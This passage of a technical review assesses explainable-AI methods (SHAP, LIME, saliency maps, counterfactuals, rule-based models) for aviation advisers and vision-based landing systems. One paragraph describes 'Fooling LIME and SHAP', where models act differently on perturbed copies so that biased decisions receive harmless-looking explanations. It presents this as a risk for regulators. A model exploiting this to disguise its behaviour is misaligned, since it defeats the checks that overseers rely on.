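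The original paper also argued that its method was the only one to meet a set of requirements. Other researchers later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports these and then proves uniqueness from four revised sets of requirements. Like the theorem on SHAP, these proofs identify one method for people who accept the requirements, but they do not show that pilots need what the requirements describe.

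### Choosing the reference

Suppose the engineers pick a baseline with good weather but no adequate runway and no hospital (R = 0, W = 1, M = 0). This baseline also scores 0.1, so there is again 0.8 to divide. Shapley values and integrated gradients now both assign 0.6 to the runway, 0 to the weather and 0.2 to the hospital. The weather drops out of the explanation even though the model and its recommendation are the same as before.

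| Method | Runway | Weather | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley or integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Shapley or integrated gradients, good-weather baseline | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Shapley or integrated gradients, airport B as baseline | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Shapley, averaged over 100 typical airports | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| LIME, all copies weighted equally | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
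| LIME, weight halved for each switched-off input | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Actual loss if this input alone becomes 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) uses simple linear models to show that a baseline of zero, though it looks neutral, can produce odd results because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. The same warning applies in aviation, where zero degrees Celsius is an ordinary winter temperature but zero fuel is an emergency.

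One reply is to use many baselines. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) argues for drawing them from real data, one at a time, and averaging the results. Suppose that among 100 typical airports, 81 have both an adequate runway and good weather, nine lack only the runway, nine lack only the weather and one lacks both. Half have a hospital nearby. The runway's attribution is 0.6 against each of the nine airports that lack only the runway, 0.3 against the one that lacks both and zero against the other 90, for an average of 0.057. The hospital's average is 0.1. A captain shown these averages as bars could conclude that the hospital matters almost twice as much as the runway, when the runway's average is low only because good runways are common.

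Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that there are so many versions of Shapley values that the uniqueness result is meaningless in practice. This may be too harsh for a diversion adviser, where the pilot's question often supplies the baseline. If the pilot asks "Why A and not B?", the baseline is B, and the answer is a single bar, hospital 0.2, which is faithful to f. "Why A at all?" has no such natural baseline, so the engineers would have to choose one for the pilot.

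### Inputs that move together

In flight data, altitude, speed and fuel are related. An aircraft on approach is low and slow, and has usually burned much of its fuel. Standard SHAP software often ignores such relations, because Lundberg and Lee assumed independent inputs to make their estimates practical. It can then combine values from different moments into an aircraft at 39,000 feet and 130 knots with full tanks. The training data contains nothing similar, so the model's output for this case is unreliable, but SHAP still includes it in the average.

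*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to fill in missing inputs: random draws from the data, draws that fit the known inputs, and draws from a model of cause and effect. The second yields conditional Shapley values, which avoid combinations of inputs that no real aircraft could produce. According to *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023), some researchers regard them as the only version consistent with the rules of probability. They require an estimate of how all the inputs vary together, which is hard to obtain. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models pre-trained on tables to compute them.

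Conditional Shapley values can credit an input the model never uses. This is their main drawback, and a better estimate does not remove it. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten inputs. After training, seven inputs had coefficients of zero, yet all seven received some credit. For the airport adviser, suppose that in the data every close airport has a hospital and every distant one has none. Conditional Shapley values would then split the hospital's credit equally between hospital and distance. The captain would read that A scored well partly because it is close, although f ignores distance.

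Correlation also affects which input ranks first. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when inputs are strongly related, no ranking of their overall importance can at once be faithful to the model, stable when developers retrain it, and free of ties. They checked the proof by computer in the language Lean. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first, and another run an equally accurate model that relies mostly on the second. The ranking must then change between runs, tie the two inputs, or be wrong about one of the models.

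Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 separately trained models and accepting ties, which brought reversals below 1%. But an aircraft may carry only one of those models, and the average would be faithful only if all of them produced the recommendation together. With a single model, a routine software update could reverse the order of two reasons on the display while the recommended airports stayed the same, and pilots would have to be told that nothing important had changed.

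### Random samples and rival methods

LIME and Kernel SHAP normally rely on random samples, so two runs on the same model and case may give different attributions. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns LIME users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty. Using more samples reduces the variation but takes longer. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable, which helps in certification, but the result still reflects just one of many possible sets of samples.

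Differences between methods are larger. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on one dataset, which described criminal defendants by seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank low the inputs that the other ranked high. Disagreement was worse for news texts, which have many more inputs, but LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well on photographs divided into patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

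Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. These specialists had as much time as they wanted, whereas a crew would see only one explanation, with no sign that another method would have ranked the reasons differently.

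*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that different explainers agree on it, with a setting for how much agreement the developer wants. This could make a display more consistent, but it would not make the explanations more faithful. In the airport example, Shapley values, integrated gradients and equally weighted LIME all give the weather 0.3, and all would mislead a captain who wants to know the effect of fog.

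A developer could also exploit the methods on purpose. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers for three datasets that decided purely by race or gender and still received harmless-looking explanations. This works because altered copies rarely resemble real cases, so a model can behave one way on real inputs and another on the copies. An aircraft manufacturer has little reason to deceive pilots, but a regulator who accepts attributions as evidence has to consider the possibility. Even if the developer has no intent to deceive, a model may behave differently on impossible inputs because nobody trained it on them.

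### Proved limits

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a user of SHAP or integrated gradients cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing when inferring from an attribution how a sufficiently flexible model, such as a neural network, would respond to a small change in an input. The result applies to all methods that are complete (the shares add up to the difference from the baseline) and linear (an input that acts separately gets the same share as it would alone).

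Suppose an adviser scores airports on crosswind alone, and gives one airport 0.9 in calm air and 0.7 in a 15-knot crosswind. With calm air as the baseline, any complete method must attribute −0.2 to the crosswind, because the attributions must add up to the change in score and crosswind is the only input. At 15 knots, the score might be falling steeply, flat, or even rising slightly after a dip. The attribution is −0.2 in every case, so it doesn't tell a captain how another five knots would change the score.

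A worst-case proof doesn't show whether trained models behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested how well attributions show whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output is sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because those models were nearly linear around each case. No method was reliable in every experiment, and users can't know beforehand which one will work.

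In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some way the model could behave on other cases that the output alone did not rule out. They proved that SHAP explanations are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth. A deep tree can isolate tiny regions, so it can match any SHAP values at one case and still do almost anything elsewhere. Collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't solve this problem.

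These results suggest that a manufacturer could make explanations more useful by guaranteeing that the model is simple in a stated sense, for example that the score cannot change faster than a given rate. If pilots or certifiers know about the guarantee, they can use an explanation to draw conclusions about nearby cases. Those conclusions would depend largely on the guarantee, however, and a model simple enough to meet it may be simple enough to show directly.

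Another objection is that SHAP can rank inputs wrongly in functions of yes-or-no variables, as shown by Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), whose work Caraker and colleagues cite. By their logical standard, an input matters if it belongs to a minimal set of inputs that is enough to fix the output. Suppose an adviser gives every military airfield 0.5, a quiet civil airfield 0.8 and a busy civil airfield 0.4. For a busy military airfield, "military" alone fixes the score at 0.5, and "busy" makes no difference. But if all four combinations are equally common in the data, the Shapley values are 0 for "military" and −0.05 for "busy". A display of these values would attribute the score to traffic, which had no effect, and omit the airfield's military status, which determined it.

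Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the calculation is correct. Knowing that the airfield is military lowers the expected score if nothing else is known and raises it by the same amount if the traffic is known. The Shapley value is the average of these effects, which is zero, and a reader who takes it as an average makes no mistake. Caraker and colleagues likewise say that SHAP computes correctly for each model. This defence is sound for analysts who study many cases, but it is a lot to expect a captain with a sick passenger to read the value as an average.

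Averaging also lets Shapley values give credit to redundant inputs. Suppose M is 1 if either of two hospitals is near, and A has both. Removing one hospital changes nothing, so neither would appear important in a test that changes one input at a time. Shapley values give each 0.1. A display that used single-input tests instead of attributions would therefore miss backups, which matter a great deal in aviation.

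### Where aviation uses them

These methods have a good record of finding faults during development. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanations highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism, a problem that could not be seen from the accuracy figure alone. The methods could similarly reveal that an adviser had learned to prefer certain airports because of a quirk in their data format.

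Günther and colleagues also accept this use, since a developer who follows a misleading hint loses some time and can check the hint against the model. Most aviation applications are of this kind. Cantero and colleagues describe one project that applied LIME and SHAP to neural networks monitoring the health of aircraft systems, and another that used LIME to explain anomalies in spacecraft telemetry. Their survey reports no error rates or response times for either project, so it offers little evidence on how faithful the explanations were. In aerodynamics, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, report that a gradient-based form of SHAP can process hundreds of millions of points in a flow at once. Engineers have used it to find the structures that matter most in turbulence and to steer the training of systems that reduce drag. But Vinuesa and colleagues warn that attribution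 maps can create a false sense of understanding, and they call for tests of faithfulness and stability. All these users work on the ground and have time to run a second method or an experiment.

### Relevance, timeliness and validity in the cockpit

Attributions provide almost exactly what EASA suggests as one kind of relevant content, the weight of each factor. Whether they help a pilot judge a recommendation depends on the baseline used. With B as the baseline, "hospital +0.2" explains the choice. It does not show that A would become unusable in fog, because both airports have good weather and the weather's share is therefore zero. A captain watching a worsening forecast needs to know the score A would have without its good weather, which is 0.3 and can be found by running the model once more.

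Computing time is less of a problem for tables than for images. On a laptop in 2016, LIME used 5,000 altered copies of the input to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds, but it needed about ten minutes for a large image network. Integrated gradients take 20 to 300 gradient calculations, but they do not work on tree models, which have no useful gradients. Checking the model's behaviour directly can take more computation. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a smoothly varying model is sensitive to any of ten inputs, with no false alarms. At a tenth of a millisecond per run, this would take two seconds, which is acceptable in cruise. An adviser could also compute explanations for all airports within reach before anyone falls ill.

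Validity is the hardest of the three to show. An inspector can easily check that the shares add up to the difference from the baseline, but a split of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 passes that check, and so does 0.6, 0 and 0.2. To accept one and reject the other, EASA or the applicant would have to write down which reference the display uses and what a pilot may conclude from a bar, then test that conclusion by changing the inputs and rerunning the model.

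## Heat maps and concept tests for camera-based systems

The airport adviser receives runway, weather and hospital as three ready-made inputs, but a camera-based system has to find a runway or another aircraft in raw pixels. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, so a list giving each number's share of credit would be too long to read. Engineers therefore use a saliency map, or heat map, which colours the image by how strongly each part influenced the output. Concept tests measure whether a concept people already use, such as runway markings, affects the output.

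### From internal values to a heat map

The simplest heat map shows the gradient ∂S/∂x for each pixel, where S is an output such as the score for "runway" and x is the pixel's value. For the airport adviser, with the inputs treated as continuous, the gradients at airport A are 0.6 for runway, 0.6 for weather and 0.2 for hospital. In fog, the runway's gradient falls to zero because f multiplies R by W. Where a score has levelled off, a gradient map can be blank over pixels that matter. Integrated gradients address this weakness.

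Occlusion does not require gradients. EASA's *CoDANN II*, the 2021 study with Daedalean, demonstrates it on a photograph of a helicopter. A rectangle moves across the picture, and the heat map shows how far the probability of "helicopter" falls at each position.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses values from inside the network. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of small filters. Each filter k in the last of these layers produces a coarse grid of values, Aᵏ, which are high where the filter finds its pattern. For an output y, Grad-CAM calculates

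αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏ)

Z is the number of cells in the grid, so αₖ is the average effect on y of raising filter k's values. L is the weighted sum of the grids with negative values set to zero, which software then enlarges to the size of the image. Suppose one filter responds to white stripes and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to grass and has a weight of −0.2. A cell over the runway markings, where the two filters have values of 4 and 1, gets 0.5·4 − 0.2·1 = 1.8 and appears bright. A cell over the grass, where the values are 0 and 5, gets −1, which becomes 0.

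Setting negative values to zero makes the map easier to read but removes evidence against the output. An engineer needs that evidence when a detector has missed an aircraft. The formula also suits classes better than positions. If y is the horizontal coordinate of a runway corner, the map keeps the regions that push the estimate right and drops those that push it left.

### Maps that ignore the network

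A heat map can look convincing but have little to do with what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, recomputing the maps at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its map should differ greatly from the original. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change. Guided Backpropagation, which keeps only positive gradients to produce cleaner pictures, gave almost the same map throughout, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation, although the signs of the attributions no longer matched the original.

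In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without any training. A runway has strong, straight edges, so a method with this fault could outline it clearly whatever the network had learned.

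Later work qualified the earlier findings about particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of the weight test depends on the images and the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests from classifiers to object detectors. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a newer type of network, designed to be interpretable patch by patch, and found that its maps changed substantially, as the test requires.

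Passing these tests shows that a map depends on the network and its training, but the map could still highlight the wrong regions. Researchers usually have no correct map to compare it with.

### Testing for a concept

A heat map can mark the start of a runway without showing whether the network responded to the painted stripes, the asphalt or the contrast with the grass. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), developed by Kim and colleagues at Google in 2018, addresses this question. For runway markings it works as follows:

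1. Collect images that show runway markings and comparable images that do not.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the internal values at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The direction v, at right angles to its boundary, points towards "more runway markings".
4. For each test image, calculate how the output changes when the internal values move slightly along v.
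5. Report the share of images for which the output rises, and compare it with the shares for directions fitted to random sets of images.

The score measures how often a concept raises the output, not by how much. Of the 100 typical airports used earlier, 90 have good weather. A small increase in M raises f at all 100, so "hospital" scores 1.0. Raising R increases f only at the 90 where W is 1, so "runway" scores 0.9. "Hospital" scores higher even though it adds 0.2 to f and "runway" adds up to 0.6.

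If every example image with markings also shows fresh asphalt, v may represent asphalt instead. Engineers can test only the concepts they think of, which rarely include the strange cues that networks sometimes pick up.

### The Daedalean landing system

EASA and Daedalean ran two joint projects, the first on visual landing guidance and the second on visual traffic detection, according to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*. The landing system uses a forward-looking camera to guide small aircraft to hard-surface runways in daylight and good visibility. One network finds the runway and crops the image around it. Another estimates the runway's geometry in the crop, from which conventional software calculates the aircraft's position. EASA classes the system as Level 1A because it only adds information, but assumes its faults could contribute to failures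 up to the hazardous class.

The methods in *CoDANN II*, to which EASA points applicants, divide into those for the whole component and those for single outputs.

| Method | What it explains | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the filters as small images | Whole component | Noisy patterns, a sign of too little training | Clean patterns do not show that training succeeded |
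| Generating an image that maximises an output | Whole component | A false cue, such as a maker's logo on helicopters | Many different images are possible, and people tend to pick the most readable |
| Finding the existing images with the highest values | Whole component | Extreme behaviour on the development data | Ordinary testing should find the same errors |
| Local approximation, such as LIME on image patches | Single output | The patches that mattered most | Depends on how the patches and neighbourhood are chosen |
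| Displaying internal values for one image | Single output | Differences between good and bad cases | Hundreds of grids to inspect |
| Saliency map | Single output | Whether the object or its surroundings triggered a detection | Some methods barely depend on the network |

These methods are an additional check for signs that a network uses the data in a way that does not fit real operations. EASA and Daedalean did not expect any of them to prove that a network is correct. The argument for correctness depends on learning assurance, which uses controlled data and statistical bounds on error.

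*CoDANN II* also lists conditions a saliency method might have to meet. The maps should depend on the trained weights and on the labels, should not use the correct answer, and should be strongest around the object and weak elsewhere. The last condition is risky as a test of the method. If a network recognises helicopters by the hangar behind them, a faithful map will be strongest on the hangar. An applicant who rejected the method for that reason would discard the evidence of the network's fault.

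The most detailed results come from the FAA's *VLS Project Report* (2022), also written with Daedalean. Nothing in the network's design forces it to use only the runway, so it could also learn from the horizon or from the approach lights beside the runway. The engineers blurred an 8-by-8-pixel square at successive points in a 128-by-128-pixel crop and measured how far the aircraft's calculated position moved. They drew separate maps for glideslope, lateral deviation, distance and altitude, on approaches to runways in Brno, Buochs and Florida. The calculated position was most sensitive to the runway's corners and lines and to the horizon. At Buochs, however, the corners mattered less and the surroundings more as the aircraft came closer.

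The engineers then blurred either the runway or the rest of the image throughout each approach. As they had hoped, blurring the runway almost always caused much larger errors than blurring the rest of the image. They marked the exceptions for further study, including eight seconds of the glideslope estimate on the Brno approach.

These maps did little to reveal the system's main weakness, which was its poor accuracy on runways it had not been trained on. In an example from partway through training, the median error in locating the runway threshold (the start of the landing surface) was 1.6 pixels on real training images but 17.3 pixels on runways excluded from training. The FAA report concludes that the network had memorised some aspects of the runways it was trained on. A heat map can look the same whether a network has memorised particular runways or learned runway geometry in general,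 because in both cases the network relies on the runway's pixels.

### Right runway, wrong position

A newer landing model makes the gap between location and use easy to calculate. Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a vision transformer, a network that divides each image into patches, to locate the four corners of a runway. It gives every patch a weight and places the corner at the weighted average of the patch centres:

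û = Σ αₚ · cₚ

Here cₚ is the centre of patch p and αₚ is its weight, with all weights adding up to 1. The weights form a heat map. Suppose the corner lies midway between two neighbouring patches whose centres are 14 pixels apart. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 put the estimate in the right place. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 highlight the same two patches, and few people would notice the difference in colour, but the estimate moves by 0.2 · 14 = 2.8 pixels. According to Valentin and colleagues, an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position of the aircraft by hundreds of metres, mainly along its track.

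The error may also arise at another stage. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes the usual stages: finding the runway, locating its corners in a cropped image and computing the position. If the crop cuts off part of the runway, the corner network can get the corners wrong even when it uses only runway pixels. A heat map also has no error margin, whereas the landing model in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) estimates the uncertainty of each corner and can reject faulty outputs.

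Valentin and colleagues went beyond heat maps and examined what the network represents internally. Their data set, LARDv2, combines runway images from two simulators and two sources of satellite imagery. This variety matters because research on vision-based landing typically relies on proprietary data or a single simulator (*LARD 2.0*, 2026). They broke the network's internal values down into 512 recurring patterns. They labelled a pattern "content" if it appeared about equally often in all four sources and "style" if it was concentrated in some of them. The content patterns they displayed responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, and the style patterns to textures and rendering artefacts.

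About 82% of the weighting in the network's final step fell on content patterns, well above an even split, since half the patterns are defined as content. But relying on the right features evidently did not ensure that the network used them precisely enough. In a version trained from scratch, the share was 80%, yet the median error was 3.2 pixels, against 1.9 for the main version. The main version's mean error was higher than its median, at 4.4 pixels, because of a long tail of difficult images.

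The content label is also imperfect, because a pattern for clear sky would count as content if all four sources showed mostly clear skies. Valentin and colleagues did not switch off individual patterns to see whether the output changes, leaving that for future work, so their evidence on cause and effect is incomplete. They did use the patterns to build a simple monitor, which checked 34 of the 512 and separated images with a runway from images without one with an AUROC of 0.96 (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance). But those images are much easier to tell apart than a correct and a slightly wrong corner estimate.

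### In testing and on short final

A heat map that shows only where the evidence lies can be enough for an engineer to find a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate wolves from huskies, and a heat map showed that it was relying on snow. Daedalean's traffic detector once identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. The detector's training images included a helicopter type whose rotor sits on a cone-shaped part. To find out whether such an error is systematic, *CoDANN II* suggests looking for other images that produce similar values inside the network. The engineer can then add training images, retrain the network and repeat the test.

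A pilot on short final, the last stretch before the runway, has only seconds to use a heat map. One of the FAA report's blur maps takes up to 12,544 runs of the network if the square stops at every pixel position in the stated range. Gradient methods are much faster, but the pilot would still have to interpret the result while flying. Four bright patches on the runway's corners would show only that the system had found the runway, which the pilot can see through the windscreen. The pilot needs to know whether the aircraft is too high, too low or off to one side. Approach lights beside the runway show part of this at a glance, and radio guidance, where installed, gives an independent check.

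Daedalean's prototype display shows the pilot an enlarged image of the runway with the detected corners drawn on it, which is more useful than a heat map. EASA calls this a powerful explanation because accurate corners lead to accurate guidance. It is also faithful, which a heat map may not be, because the software calculates the position from the geometry on display. The pilot can compare the drawn corners with the real ones without knowing anything about the network. This check is weakest far from the airport, where the runway may be less than ten pixels wide and a small error in the angle between its sides can produce a large error in position. EASA's entry for this system under EXP-17, the objective on valid explanations, cites only the system's uncertainty estimates. These indicate how far off the guidance may be, but not whether pilots can spot a misplaced corner.

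Traffic detection is harder to explain to a pilot. An enlarged picture of another aircraft lets the pilot confirm a correct detection, but a missed aircraft produces no picture. *CoDANN II* classifies an unannounced loss of the detector as hazardous when another aircraft poses a threat. It suggests giving engineers a map of the detector's confidence across the whole image, including values too low to trigger an alert. The safety assessment assumes that pilots stay as alert to other traffic as they would be without the system.

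## Counterfactual explanations and models readable by design

Two approaches could make a diversion adviser's output as easy to check as the runway corners on Daedalean's display. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in conditions that would change the output, such as "if there were fog at A, the adviser would recommend B". A model readable by design needs no separate explanation, because a person can follow its calculation.

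### The smallest change that alters the advice

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell gave the usual formulation in 2017. For an input x that leads to the recommendation g(x), software looks for the altered input x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to g(x′) ≠ g(x)

Here d measures the size of the change. For a numerical output f, the software can minimise λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) instead, where y′ is the target output, and raise λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by that input's typical spread in the data, so that 100 metres of runway and 100 knots of wind don't count as equal changes.

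In the choice between airports A and B, x has six yes-or-no inputs, three for each airport. If d counts how many inputs change, the smallest possible change is one, and there are six to try:

| Single change | Score of A | Score of B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's weather falls below minima | 0.3 | 0.7 | B |
| A loses its runway | 0.3 | 0.7 | B |
| A loses its hospital | 0.7 | 0.7 | Tie |
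| B gains a hospital | 0.9 | 0.9 | Tie |
| B's weather falls below minima | 0.9 | 0.1 | A |
| B loses its runway | 0.9 | 0.1 | A |

Either of two changes would switch the recommendation to B. They are equally small, so the optimisation gives no basis for choosing which to show. The choice matters to a captain, because fog can form within the hour but a runway seldom closes. An engineer could make likely changes count as smaller, but d would then include a judgement about the weather that f does not, and someone would have to justify it. The adviser could also show both changes. That is practical for two, but an airport with 16 inputs has 16 possible single changes and 120 possible pairs.

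Some counterfactuals describe situations that could hardly occur, such as a hospital appearing next to B during the flight. The fog example is more deceptive because it changes the weather only at A. If the airports are close together, one fog bank may cover both. The scores would then be 0.3 and 0.1, and the adviser would still recommend A although neither airport was usable. Developers can restrict the search to realistic combinations, but that requires the same hard-to-obtain estimates as conditional Shapley values.

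The search can also return a larger change than necessary. *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (2026) trains a program to alter one input at a time until the predicted class flips. In its worked example, the program alters three of the four inputs, and the example doesn't show whether the last alteration alone would have flipped the class. A captain who read "if A had fog and no hospital, B would be better" might conclude that fog alone would not make B better.

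Counterfactuals have a clear advantage over attributions under EXP-17, EASA's objective on valid explanations. An inspector can check a counterfactual by rerunning the adviser with the stated change, without first agreeing on a baseline.

### Why A rather than B

A diversion is a choice between a few named airports, so "Why A rather than B?" is a natural question for a crew, and often the captain already has B in mind. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025) assessed 11 operational goals in air traffic management and concluded that controllers are less likely to want an explanation when the advice matches their own solution. If pilots are similar, the adviser could omit the explanation when its advice matches the captain's choice and otherwise explain only why it recommends A over B.

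In the table, the two airports differ only in the hospital input, so the hospital is the reason for choosing A over B. But the smallest changes that would make B win are to A's weather and runway. A display that answered the captain's question with the nearest counterfactual would cite A's good weather, although B's weather is just as good. "Why A rather than B?" and "What would make B better?" therefore need separate answers, one to help the captain judge the advice now and one to tell the crew what to watch on the way to A.

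*From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) compared counterfactuals with plain causal explanations in automated buildings. The 17 participants preferred causal explanations under time pressure, because the language was simpler, and counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem. The study was small and did not involve aircraft, but it suggests showing the causal explanation ("A has a hospital nearby") first and the counterfactual ("fog at A would favour B") when the crew has more time.

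### Explaining a learned policy

Reinforcement learning produces a policy, which assigns an action to each situation (state). Explaining one action is harder than explaining one score because the action's value depends on everything that follows it.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) gives a small example in which one simulated aircraft crosses a square 40 nautical miles wide from top to bottom, with a no-fly zone of 5 miles' radius in the middle. At each step the aircraft turns 5 degrees left or right, or holds its heading. A neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after action a in state s, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. The agent loses 200 points for entering the zone and 2 for each step away from the target, and it gains 200 for leaving the square exactly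 at the target.

To explain the agent, Mehmeti and colleagues calculated the gradient of the highest Q-value with respect to each of six inputs and drew the results as bars. On a sample flight, the zone's coordinates had the longest bars near the zone, and the distance to the target had the longest bar later. They interpreted this as a shift from safety to efficiency. However, the zone stays in the same place in the environment they describe, so the network could not learn how to respond to a zone elsewhere. A long bar for the zone's coordinates is therefore weak evidence that the agent is responding to the zone. Mehmeti and colleagues left counterfactuals for future work and did not test the display with controllers.

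A counterfactual for this agent can change either the state or the action. Changing the state means finding a similar situation in which the agent would act differently. If the zone lay slightly more than 5 miles to one side, the straight path would be clear, and a sensible agent would hold its heading. This agent has only encountered one zone, so its response could be almost anything. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have applied such methods only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games, where controlled studies found that they helped people understand the agent.

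A counterfactual that changes the aircraft's action requires simulating what would have happened next. If a controller asks why the aircraft turned left instead of flying straight, the explanation could compare the two paths. Flying straight would have taken it into the zone and lost 200 points, while turning left took it out of the square 2 miles from the target and earned 180 points, less any penalties on the way. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found six works that compare sequences in this way, mostly by reward and sometimes by the actions taken or the types of risk. A controller would need the comparison in miles of separation and extra distance flown, because points have no meaning outside the training program.

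"Why not?" questions can also be broader. *TalkToAgent* (2025) distinguishes questions about one action, a style of behaviour (why not fly more conservatively?) and a different strategy. Dong (2025), in *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous action reinforcement learning*, looks for alternatives that would have produced better results than the agent's choice. This is more useful for finding faults than an explanation that only justifies the choice. All these answers depend on the simulator, so if it underestimates the wind, they will make the wrong action look convincing.

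Recent work with air traffic controllers increasingly shows them information they already use. Project Bluebird, a partnership of the British air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is developing agents that propose clearances. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching two of these agents in simulation. Hawk follows rules and Falcon optimises the plans of several aircraft together; neither was trained by reinforcement learning. The display marked the "relevant" aircraft, those that limit what the agent can do with a given flight. This gives controllers a simple counterfactual, since without those aircraft the agent could choose another clearance. For Falcon, the display also drew the planned routes. The controllers saw the benefit of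 complete plans but found them "a lot to interpret", and they understood Hawk more easily.

The same display could work for a learned policy if its developers can establish which aircraft actually influence it. *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control* (Hamm, 2026) uses SHAP and saliency maps for such agents, but both methods have the weaknesses already described.

### Rules a person can read

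The airport score f is readable because it is a short formula. It can also be written as a rule list, which a person reads from the top until a rule applies:

1. If the runway is inadequate or the weather is below minima, the score is 0.3 with a hospital nearby and 0.1 without one.
2. Otherwise, the score is 0.9 with a hospital nearby and 0.7 without one.

These two rules cover all eight cases. Engineers can write such rules or have a program learn them from data. Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute describes one such program in *World2Rules Learns Patterns of Unsafe Aircraft Behavior*. World2Rules learns safety rules from ordinary airport traffic and documented violations, and identifies the rule an aircraft is about to break. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) applies the idea to a reinforcement-learning agent's reward. Its method learns a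 tree of rules that scores fast-jet manoeuvres and gives a reason for each score, so people can at least read what the agent is rewarded for.

For its Intelligent Pilot Advisory System, DLR has concentrated on learning classifier systems. Würfel, Djartov and colleagues, in *Intelligent Pilot Advisory System*, considered them among the most suitable models because people can understand them more easily. A learning classifier system is a population of IF–THEN rules that a program improves by trial and selection. In the version that DLR uses, each rule has a condition, a small linear formula for its prediction and a fitness that reflects its past accuracy. Training repeats four steps:

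1. Find all the rules whose conditions match the current case.
2. Average their predictions, weighted by fitness.
3. Compare the predictions with the correct answer and adjust each rule's formula, error estimate and fitness.
4. From time to time, copy fit rules, mix and mutate their conditions, and delete weak rules to keep the population within its limit.

Suppose two rules match airport A. One predicts 0.9 and has a fitness of 0.8, and the other predicts 0.5 and has a fitness of 0.2. The system's score is (0.8·0.9 + 0.2·0.5)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.82. A rule list would have used only one rule here, but the reader of a learning classifier system has to combine several, so the number of rules that match at once matters as much as the total number of rules.

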